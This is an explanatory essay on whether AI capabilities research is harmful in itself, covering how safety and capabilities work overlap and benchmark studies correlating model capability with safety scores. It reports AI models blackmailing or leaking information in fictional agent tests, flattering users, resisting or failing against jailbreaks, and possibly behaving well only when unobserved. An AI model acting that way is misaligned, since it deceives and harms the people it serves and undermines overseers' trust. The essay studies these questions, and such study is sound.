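# Is Working on AI Capabilities Harmful in Itself? How the Answer Depends on the Overlap Between Safety and Capabilities Research

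## What are capabilities work and safety work, and what would make one harmful?

AI developers commonly distinguish capabilities work from safety work. Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to enable AI systems to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety work is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Some people who fear advanced AI hold that capabilities work is harmful in itself and that a conscientious engineer should refuse it. Others answer that the two can't be separated, because many methods that make systems safer also make them more useful. The dispute matters most at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models of their time and employ people to do both kinds of work.

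A system's capabilities are roughly what it can do at its best. Training a programming assistant to finish jobs it used to fail at is capabilities work, and so is designing a faster chip for training models. Trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, and then closing the gaps found, is safety work. Some projects are both. If engineers stop a chatbot from inventing facts, a nurse who asks it about a dose is less likely to be misled, and the company has a better product to sell. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers who want such projects, lists factual accuracy among more than a dozen topics.

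Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This definition depends on what "pursue" means. *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the example of a chess program. Its programmers intend it to win, so if it wins more often, it seems more aligned as well as more capable. One reply defines alignment by what the system is trying to do, so a weak program that tries to win is already aligned and is merely bad at chess. The person who gave the chess example was not quite satisfied, and pointed out that GPT-4 gave users what they wanted more often than GPT-3 did, mainly because OpenAI had put more computing power into it.

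"Safety" is a looser word. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which covers almost anything that can go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable products, loss of human control and effects on the labour market. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute recalls that the term caught on around 2015. He thinks people who feared human extinction from AI adopted it partly to gain respectability, by grouping their concern with problems like preventing self-driving car crashes.

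The worry about capabilities work is mostly about timing. If AI systems able to do great damage arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe, then work that brings them sooner adds to the risk, whatever the intentions behind it. A safety method that is ready too early does little harm by comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that if development goes twice as fast, new models replace old ones in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use models of any given level for safety research. But faster development reduces safety only if the knowledge that safety requires takes time to gather and does not simply come with the more capable system.

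### Sorting research

Anyone worried that capabilities research is harmful needs to know which research counts as capabilities research. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that this is hard to determine because "aligned" and "capable" are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. We can ask how much a particular model can do and, separately, what it is trying to do. One forum commenter's heuristic is that a capability makes any goal easier for the system to reach, while alignment makes goals the operator does not want relatively harder to reach. A research project can't be classified this way because it produces ideas that other people put to uses the researcher did not choose. Ngo draws a comparison with Darwin, whose study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. He also thinks much machine learning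 research falls outside both categories, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and will not carry over to general systems. He calls this "applications research".

People still sort projects because they have grants to award and careers to choose. Ngo argues against the obvious method, which is to count whatever makes AI safer as safety research, because nobody can reliably predict a project's effects. His examples are all work that people did in the name of alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better, made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, lets people inspect a model's reasoning and can also help them get more capable behaviour from it. The Machine Intelligence Research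 Institute (MIRI), which studied the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, kept that research secret because its staff thought it might speed up AI.

People would disagree about which effects are good even if they could predict them perfectly. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard, as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky does, may regard most existing research as useless or worse, whereas Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, has defended developing that technique. A single advance can also lower one risk and raise another. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of language models that avoid harmful answers more reliably as they improve but may also become better at deceiving people.

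Sorting work by its effect also leaves nothing to investigate about whether capabilities work is harmful. If "capabilities work" means "work that raises the risk", it is harmful by definition.

A commenter under Ngo's post proposed classifying research by the researcher's aim instead. By this definition, alignment research primarily aims to make AI systems aligned, and capabilities research primarily aims to make them more capable. The commenter wanted many of the people who focus on designing a training run that yields AGI to focus instead on whether the system their colleagues are about to build would be aligned, and how to improve the odds.

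Ngo replied with two cases that are awkward for this definition. An interpretability researcher may simply want to understand how neural networks work, and so have neither aim. And a team may train a new frontier model so that alignment researchers can study it, which the commenter's definition would count as alignment research. Ngo was willing to bet that some of the people who build Anthropic's largest models think of their work this way. He also argued that scientists should judge research rather than the motives behind it, and that funding people based on their motives will reward those who know the right things to say. He added that curiosity has historically produced more breakthroughs than concern about outcomes, citing Darwin and Newton.

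The commenter conceded that pure curiosity about neural networks could count as basic science, rather than alignment or capabilities. The commenter also agreed that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful it seems and ignore the applicant's intentions. But the definition was meant for giving advice, and it still had an advantage there, because a researcher can tell what she is trying to do far more easily than she can trace the long-term consequences of her work. Ngo's main example tends to support the commenter. He cited Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, as someone who had done more for alignment than almost anyone. Another participant in the thread, who had thought about the problem in detail, found Olah's work interesting but nearly irrelevant to alignment. If informed people can disagree that much about the effects of a famous body of research, a junior engineer is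 unlikely to be able to classify her own work by its effects.

An observer can learn something about a researcher from their aim, but very little about how dangerous the research is. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that arguments over alignment and capabilities are often really about whether somebody is a good person for doing the research, but a good person can still hasten a disaster. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also define the field by aim, so that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They want to settle who belongs in the field because its boundaries affect who gets funding and whom policymakers consult. They also want every effort within the field judged on its merits, so belonging to it doesn't prove that a project does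 good.

Ngo's own proposal uses two features of the research itself. One is whether it focuses on worst-case or average behaviour. Most machine-learning research tries to raise average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws the same contrast, using the example of a system that scores 99.9% on a benchmark. The 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative about safety than the score is. Ngo compares this with computer security, which could in principle be part of all good software engineering but in practice tends to get done only when it is some team's main job.

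A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* objected that the word "average" leaves unclear which range of situations one is averaging over, and that rare failures can have systematic causes. The reviewer preferred to distinguish fragile methods, which suffice when people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, from robust methods, which people need when they cannot tolerate even one failure. This distinction is better, but customers pay for robustness too. A bank will not let an AI agent move money if it empties the wrong account once in ten thousand transfers, so an engineer who removes that rare error also makes it possible to sell the agent to banks.

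The other feature is whether the research seeks understanding or performance. Ngo writes that engineering tries to make things work, while science tries to find out how they work. He wants more science, especially on what goes on inside a model, because he thinks behaviour alone cannot reveal a system's motives. He concedes that understanding is too broad a test by itself, since a scientific account of optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) will mostly help people design better ones. The reviewer noted that research on a model's internals can also be shallow if it finds only that changing some setting improves the score.

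Ngo put the two features together in a grid. The explanations in brackets are glosses on his entries.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (larger models, more data and computing power) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science (how training works) | Scalable oversight (supervising models that know more than their supervisors) | AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned) |
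| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations) | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) |

Research near the top left counts as capabilities research and research near the bottom right as alignment research, with a spectrum between them. Ngo admits that the placements are subjective. A project's place on the grid also doesn't settle whether anyone should work on it. The commenter thought that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations would not be particularly useful and might even do harm. Ngo agreed and said he would add that a project's feasibility matters too. Eighteen months later, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) listed "alignment research" among the concepts so vague or confused that relying on them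 makes it hard to think clearly about AGI.

For the narrower question of whether capabilities work is harmful, labeling work by its aim is probably the least bad option. An engineer can say that she means to make models more capable without settling what effects that will have. But Ngo's case of a frontier model trained for alignment research shows that a very large training run can count as safety work if the people who order it have safety in mind, so labeling work by its aim doesn't remove the need to examine its effects.

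### What "intrinsically harmful" could mean

The phrase "intrinsically harmful" is slightly odd, because harm is an effect of an act, while an intrinsic property belongs to the act regardless of its effects. People who call capabilities work intrinsically harmful may mean quite different things.

People who call capabilities work harmful in itself may mean that building more capable AI is wrong whatever its effects, as some people hold that torture is wrong even when it would save lives. This claim can't be refuted with benchmark results or accident records. It has to be judged by moral argument, and the judgment depends partly on one's moral theory.

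They may mean that capabilities work is harmful in every realistic case because of its consequences. This is a factual claim, and a single realistic project that made AI systems more capable and left the world safer would refute it. The chatbot that stops inventing facts may be such a project. Someone who holds the claim would reply that a more reliable chatbot earns more money, which funds the next and more dangerous model, so the project did harm after all. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how large that later effect is.

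Or they may mean that capabilities work is harmful by default, with exceptions. A person who wants to do it then needs a reason to think that this project, in this place and at this time, is different. An ambulance driver has such a reason for breaking the speed limit, and the limit is still a good rule. A counterexample therefore doesn't refute the claim. Opponents would have to show that exceptions are so common, or so easy to recognise, that the default is a bad guide.

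The strength of someone's language is a poor guide to which claim they hold. In a forum exchange with Ngo, one participant called frontier AI research intrinsically dangerous and among the most dangerous research programmes civilisation has ever pursued. But the same person wanted the training of large models to wait only until most professional researchers agreed on a rough design that was more likely to help people than to kill them, even if that took decades. This position is a severe default against training rather than an absolute prohibition, because it would lapse once researchers agreed on such a design.

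Much of the argument between these camps concerns entanglement, the degree to which progress on safety produces progress on capabilities and vice versa. The two problems can range from orthogonal, where progress on one doesn't affect the other, to convergent, where solving one amounts to solving the other. Entanglement bears differently on three claims: that capabilities work is wrong whatever its effects, that it always does harm, and that it does harm by default. Someone who learns that the two kinds of work overlap heavily therefore still has to ask which claim the overlap is meant to answer.

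## How separate could the two kinds of work be?

Two numbers make views on entanglement easier to compare. Let c be the number of months by which a project advances capabilities, and s the number by which it advances safety. If a new training method lets a lab build a model in September instead of December, c is 3. If the method also lets researchers find out how to stop such models from lying in October instead of December, s is 2. Both numbers compare what happens with the project to what would happen without it, and either can be negative.

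We can then group people by the values they expect. The table lists five positions and the value of s that each implies for a piece of capabilities work with c = 6.

| Position | What its holders believe | s when c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Capabilities work sets safety back | Below 0 |
| Orthogonal | Capabilities work leaves safety where it was, and safety work leaves capabilities where they were | 0 |
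| Partly entangled | Each kind of work advances the other, but by less than it advances its own aim | Between 0 and 6 |
| Convergent | Work of either kind advances both equally | 6 |
| Safety-dominant | Capabilities work advances safety more than it advances capabilities | Above 6 |

The scale is a way of ordering views, not an established theory. Benchmark trends give a rough idea of c, but estimating s would require knowing how much safety research remains.

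Someone can fear that capabilities work leaves safety researchers less time without believing that s is negative. If c is 6 and s is 0, dangerous systems arrive half a year sooner while safety methods arrive when they would have anyway, and c already includes the lost time. For s to be negative, the work has to delay safety methods or break existing ones. For example, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* notes that a change in how developers build models may force interpretability researchers to change their methods, and that longer inputs and uploaded documents may give attackers new ways in.

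If a project speeds up a part of safety research that would have been ready in time anyway, its s is 0, however many papers it produces. In the same way, a builder who gets the roof tiles early doesn't finish the house any sooner if the foundations take another year.

### Who holds which view

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, comes closest to the view that safety and capabilities work are opposed, though he claims this only about robustness. In *the special case fallacy*, he writes that making neural networks more robust against adversarial inputs generally makes them less capable, because good average performance and good worst-case performance compete for the same resources. If so, an engineer who improves average performance tends to make the worst failures worse.

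A commenter on his post in effect holds half of the orthogonal position. They think that making models better at pursuing arbitrary goals is very unlikely to make them safe unless someone also steers them better, so s is about 0 for capabilities work. The commenter doesn't say whether safety work advances capabilities. Someone could believe that it does but that capabilities work doesn't advance safety. MIRI's decision to keep its research secret fits that view better than orthogonality.

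OpenAI has described safety and capabilities work as partly entangled. Its strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, calls it "a false dichotomy" to talk about the two separately, but adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. If the problems were convergent, every project would advance both equally and no choice of projects could change that ratio. According to *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, claimed that alignment and capabilities research are not always a dichotomy, which leaves open that they sometimes are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence. The company's launch statement, as The Courier (2024) reported, promised to approach "safety and capabilities in tandem" and to keep safety ahead, which is possible only if the company can advance safety more than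 capabilities.

It is hard to find anyone who defends full convergence, where s equals c for every project. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes the closest claim, from a machine-learning paper: "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer, and it is negative if the safer system is also more useful. The machine-learning researchers found that large models could learn alignment alongside other skills. That suggests safety training did little to reduce those models' capabilities, so its c was not much below zero. It doesn't show that s and c were equal.

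The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took a safety-dominant view of language agents in an entry for an essay contest on AI risk. A language agent repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do, and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. Developers can write the agent's goal in English, where they might otherwise have to turn it into a numerical reward. That should prevent mistakes like one in a boat-racing game, where the program learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Developers can also read the agent's plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from earlier figures that implied a risk of about 10% that AGI, once built, would escape human control with catastrophic results. They argued that language agents should lower such estimates by roughly a factor of ten, and that research into the capabilities of language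 agents therefore deserves priority.

This advantage lasts only as long as the readable plan directs the agent. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model*, which discusses a similar argument, a critic expected developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement learning, which rewards the whole system for its results. The planning would then move inside the model, where people can't simply read it. Frontier labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the forecast has held up fairly well, though many models still write out a good deal of their reasoning in words.

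*When capabilities work is the safe bet* makes a more general version of the safety-dominant case. Let p be the probability that the first superintelligent AI is a language model, a the probability of catastrophe if it is, and b the probability of catastrophe if it isn't. The overall risk is pa + (1 − p)b, so raising p by an amount d lowers the risk by d(b − a). If a is 20% and b is 60%, an engineer who raises p by five percentage points lowers the risk by two points. These figures are invented, and the author warns readers not to take the numbers in the post seriously either. The author also concedes that raising p may be far harder than helping in other ways, since many people are already trying to build superintelligence out of language models. The formula has no term for time, so it omits any harm from superintelligence arriving sooner.

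### Four things that people call entanglement

People who agree that safety and capabilities are entangled may mean different things by it. Some mean a conceptual link, that safety is one of the things a capable system does. Some mean a causal link, that the same technique can make a system both safer and more capable. Others mean that safety researchers need capable models to study, or that safety makes a product sellable.

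A definition is enough to create the conceptual kind of overlap. If helpfulness is part of alignment, then a more helpful assistant is better aligned by definition. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, recounts how Anthropic's first paper set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and presented this as alignment research. The author finds it close to absurd that Anthropic described building the predecessor of its Claude models as tackling alignment directly, and thinks Anthropic was inventing such assistants to have something to align.

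Causal entanglement is easier to test, because researchers can apply a technique and measure what changes. *Alignment and capabilities* cites a 2018 paper in which Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate between AI systems to keep them aligned with human goals. Debate also improved accuracy at classifying images. A participant in the same discussion offers, as further examples, most methods for making models robust and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The claim about robustness contradicts Gao, and only measurements can settle the disagreement.

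OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Safety research can depend on capabilities research in this way without contributing to it, since a safety technique might need to be tested on a frontier model but do nothing to make models more capable. Some people also want capable models as research assistants. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) considers a plan to build an AI that does AI research at expert level, have it solve the alignment problem, and only then deploy AGI. The author agrees that AI should help with safety research but doubts the plan, partly because there may be no clear gap in time for the AI researcher to solve alignment.

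OpenAI later made a related claim about the public. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company calling it "an advantage for safety" that models have steadily grown more useful, because society can get to know the technology as it develops. But this benefit comes from taking small steps. An engineer who speeds up the steps doesn't add to it, and may leave people less time to adjust to each one.

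Commercial entanglement works through money. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists enabling product launches as one attraction of alignment work for people who care mostly about capabilities. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests leaves the model behind it unchanged, so technically it adds nothing to capabilities. But if the company couldn't have launched without the filter, its c is still above zero, because sales help pay for the next model.

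Chatbot behavior that pleases customers is sometimes unsafe. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery of OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery became so bad that OpenAI withdrew an update, which suggests that commercial pressure can also correct a fault once it is embarrassing enough. But the essay's author thinks that even after the withdrawal, the model was a major cause of users' delusions and of suicides that a chatbot had encouraged. If so, the correction left the model far from safe.

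A person can accept one of these relations and reject another. Gao grants, for the sake of argument, that safety is a special case of capability, but denies that work on one therefore helps the other. Safe Superintelligence accepts that the technical problems belong together but rejects the commercial relation. Its founders promised that safety would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. An engineer who defends her job by saying that nobody can separate safety from capabilities may be relying on any of the four relations. If she means that her employer needs safe products to earn money, she hasn't yet given a reason to think that her own work makes anything safer.

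### Is safety just part of being capable?

The conceptual argument for convergence is most persuasive when it starts from what people want. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server and the agent deletes the payroll records. That frees up space, but it isn't what the company wanted, and a better agent would have known that. People also want their machines not to deceive, rob or kill them. A system that does what people want is therefore both useful and safe, and an engineer who makes systems better at this is working on safety, whether or not she thinks of it that way.

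Gao calls this kind of reasoning the special case fallacy. Travelling to the moon and climbing a ladder are both ways of leaving the Earth's surface, but that is no reason for someone who wants to reach the moon to build ladders. Similarly, even if safety is part of capability, progress on capability in general may bring no progress on safety.

Gao thinks this much is obvious, but argues that the two aims often conflict. For example, a neural network can store more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. This raises the network's average performance, but the overlapping concepts interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit the interference to cause much worse failures than the network would otherwise have.

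Gao's ladder analogy shows that even if safety is a special case of capability, capabilities work doesn't necessarily advance it. A defender of convergence can accept this and still question whether today's research is like building a ladder. Engineers who set altitude records with rockets years before the moon landing were also only getting further from the Earth, but the landing depended on what they learned. Whether AI capabilities work contributes to safety in this way may vary by project.

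Two aims compete for a network's capacity when that capacity is fixed, but capabilities researchers keep increasing it. A larger network could use the extra capacity to keep its concepts separate, but that depends on what developers train it for. If they train mainly for average performance, they may well get more concepts with just as much overlap.

The defender can also point out that customers, like the bank that won't let an unreliable agent move its money, want to avoid rare disasters. But customers can pay only for reliability that they can check, which is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose an agent behaves well in every test but would betray its users in some situation that nobody has tried. As far as anyone can measure, it does what people want. The conceptual argument works only if "does what people want" also covers the untested situation, while capabilities work usually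 improves what engineers can measure. Someone who uses the argument to draw conclusions about capabilities work is therefore using "capable" in two senses.

It also matters whose wants count. A system that does exactly what a terrorist wants is useful to the terrorist and dangerous to everyone else. A defender can reply that a safe system does what people in general want, but such a system is harder to build and isn't what any single customer is asking for.

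The conceptual argument therefore gives little reason to expect s to equal c, but some reason to expect s to be above zero where the failures that annoy customers resemble those safety researchers fear. Deleting payroll records is probably such a failure, but behaving well only while people are watching probably isn't.

### Orthogonal goals and orthogonal research

The commenter who answered Gao by appealing to orthogonality was drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system might aim to cure diseases or to turn the planet into paperclips, and if it wanted paperclips, its intelligence would only make it better at producing them. If Bostrom is correct, nobody can rely on a machine to work out what is right and then do it just because it is intelligent enough, so the boldest version of convergence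 fails.

But Bostrom's thesis is about which AI systems are possible, whereas entanglement is about what happens when people do research. A car can travel at almost any speed in almost any direction, so speed and direction are orthogonal in Bostrom's sense, yet better tyres let the driver both go faster and steer more precisely. Similarly, every combination of intelligence and goals might be possible even if the methods developers actually use affect both. RLHF affects both, for example, but that doesn't make Bostrom's thesis less plausible.

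The thesis also gives no probabilities. Developers train models on human writing and human judgements rather than picking at random from all possible systems. This training might produce goals close to human ones, or goals that only look close until the system has enough power to act on them. The thesis is compatible with both outcomes.

The commenter added a premise that more capability won't bring safety unless someone also steers the models better. This premise about research may be true, but it leaves open whether capabilities work itself tends to improve the steering. The answer depends on particular techniques, so we can't find it by reasoning about possible minds.

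### How entanglement can change

Whether a safety technique affects capabilities can depend on the model. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a paper reporting that alignment training reduced the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but not those of larger models. Researchers who had worked only with small models could reasonably have concluded that safety training reduces capabilities.

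Entanglement may also weaken as models improve. A participant in *Alignment and capabilities* recalls Yudkowsky saying that all the techniques he knows for getting AI to do what people intend stop working once the AI is capable enough. If Yudkowsky is right, RLHF makes today's models behave better but does little to help control the models that could do the most damage. Since s measures when the necessary safety methods are ready, RLHF's s would then be close to zero, while the capabilities it added would remain.

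Some researchers want to increase entanglement on purpose. In the discussion under their post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, they accept that a negative tax doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They say this is why they want techniques that improve alignment and capabilities together, so that anyone trying to build the most capable AI would have a selfish reason to adopt them and drop more dangerous approaches. Such a technique would have a large c by design. They are betting that developers will give up the dangerous approaches rather than use both.

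*What just happened?* describes a different kind of change, in how people use the words. It argues that over the past decade the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, partly for social reasons. Researchers justified their projects by their expected effect on the future, could easily imagine some future in which a given project helped, and were reluctant to accuse colleagues of rationalising. If this is right, the merging of the labels is poor evidence that the problems have converged, and much of the work that labs called alignment may have had a high c and a low s all along. The author still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

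The author sees the same thing in current projects. Anthropic has been pushing to automate alignment research, and an AI that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. People who defend this work reply that in some circumstances an AI may be good at one without being good at the other, and that their efforts could make a difference in those cases.

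## Do AI systems become safer as they become more capable?

If capabilities work makes AI systems safer, more capable models should do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked this across dozens of language models. The more capable models scored clearly higher on around half of the safety benchmarks and worse on several others. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which a company can easily do if its safety score goes up whenever it trains a bigger model.

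### One number for capability

To give each model a single capability score, Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They did the same separately for 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If B(i, j) is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark j, and w(j) is that benchmark's weight, model i's capability score is the sum of B(i, j) × w(j) over all twelve benchmarks.

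This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the rest. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for only about a twelfth of the variation, given plenty of models. Among the chat models whose scores the paper lists, the sum ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

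In the last step, Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on safety benchmarks where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

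A correlation of 80% between a safety benchmark and capability would be high, and the benchmark would rank models much as another capability benchmark does. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%.

### What rose and what fell

The table gives a selection of the results for chat models.

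| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions on loans, transplants and the like don't vary with age, gender or race | 33.2% |
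| RMS calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
| GCG | It resists jailbreaks that add a computed string of text to a request | −28.4% |
| TAP | It resists jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer back to them | −66.8% |
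| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Ren and colleagues describe the correlations between capability and jailbreak resistance as low. That is fair for GCG, since a correlation of that size among 26 models could easily be chance. But all the correlations are negative, so these data provide no evidence that the more capable models were harder to jailbreak.

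Models that knew more about ethics did not behave more ethically in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds.

Whether a property seems to improve with capabilities can depend as much on how researchers score it as on the property itself. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Ren and colleagues tested calibration with two common formulas, and found that the RMS calibration error had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score's correlation is higher because it adds a second term to the squared calibration error, the average of a(1 − a), where a is how often the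 model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but this term is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.05 for the other. A company using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" when its model had only become more accurate.

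The "around half" figure doesn't show that capability brings about half of safety. QuALITY and GPQA are plainly tests of ability, and they are on the list only because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, correlated with capability at 77.7%. The number of benchmarks also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions but knows more about making pathogens might well be more dangerous overall, and Ren and colleagues say that rising capabilities do not necessarily reduce risk.

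Still, some of these correlations support a modest version of entanglement. Where a benchmark captures a property that people care about, such as avoiding common misconceptions, the more capable models had more of that property. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) advises safety researchers to leave such problems to capabilities researchers and work on those that will remain in larger models. That advice makes sense only if capabilities work has an s above zero on some parts of safety and zero or below on others.

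### Correlation, slope and cause

In a comment on that post, nostalgebraist questioned the use of correlation. If every model scored between 90% and 91% on a benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a new model's gain of a fraction of a point would be too small to advertise as a safety advance. The slope of the line through the scores would show how small the gains are, because it measures how many points a model gains as capability rises. For an ordinary correlation r, the slope is r multiplied by the spread of the benchmark scores and divided by the spread of the capability scores. nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread alongside the correlation, or only the slope.

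adamk replied that the team hadn't thought closely about which was preferable, and had mainly used correlations to have one standard measure for all the benchmarks. He agreed that the spread was a more natural way to put the point. If scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a technique aimed at safety will probably stand out, even when the correlation with capability is high.

nostalgebraist seems right about safetywashing. For someone deciding whether to do capabilities work, slope is also the more relevant quantity, because she wants to know how much safer the models get. Its drawback is that a point on TruthfulQA and a point on a jailbreak test are not worth the same, so slopes can't be compared across benchmarks without a judgement about which failures matter.

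Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers of newer models have had more safety research to draw on. That research may therefore have produced the better scores, which is a problem for both correlation and slope. shash42 added that if future developers remove knowledge about weapons from their models, benchmarks for that knowledge will start to correlate positively with capability. Choosing which models to include can also change a correlation. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for later models.

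Suppose a company doubles its safety team every time it doubles its computing power. Its models might become steadily safer, and capability and safety would correlate almost perfectly, even if its capabilities researchers contributed nothing to safety (s = 0). A negative correlation wouldn't prove that capabilities work does harm either, since developers might have trained their larger models harder to please users. To find out how capabilities work affects safety, someone has to change a model's capability and keep the safety work the same.

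### Newer models, and tests of agents

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old and mostly weak by current standards. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 behave as agents, taking actions with software tools. They measured capability by averaging standardised results on MMLU and GPQA.

More capable models were better at finishing customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 60%. But in fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable models did so more often. The correlation between capability and good behaviour in these scenarios was −44% across 21 models. Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (8%).

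Wang and colleagues then added more models. The correlation for blackmail and leaking weakened to −16% across 40 models, and the one for jailbreaks rose to 34% across 41. Among the 19 added models, the correlation for blackmail and leaking was 7%. The interval around the change includes zero, and Wang and colleagues say the data don't establish that the link between capability and misbehaviour differs between generations of models.

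They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. So a claim about capability and safety that rests on a handful of models deserves little weight.

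Sometimes the more capable model behaved much better. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the highest GPQA score of the 18 models in the main comparison, at 77.2%, and blackmailed or leaked in only 1% of its decisions. Mistral-Large scored 44.0% and blackmailed or leaked in 85%. The developer seems to matter a lot. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the models' ranks on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on jailbreaks. They stress that this is not evidence of cause, and they had only a few models from each developer. But we would expect this result if safety depended heavily on how a company trains its models, not just on how capable they are.

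A weak model may also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score, 0.89 out of 1. But on R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' actions, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, so its AgentHarm score is weak evidence of good judgement. A negative correlation between capability and scores like AgentHarm's may arise partly because stronger models are better at completing tasks, whether harmful or not.

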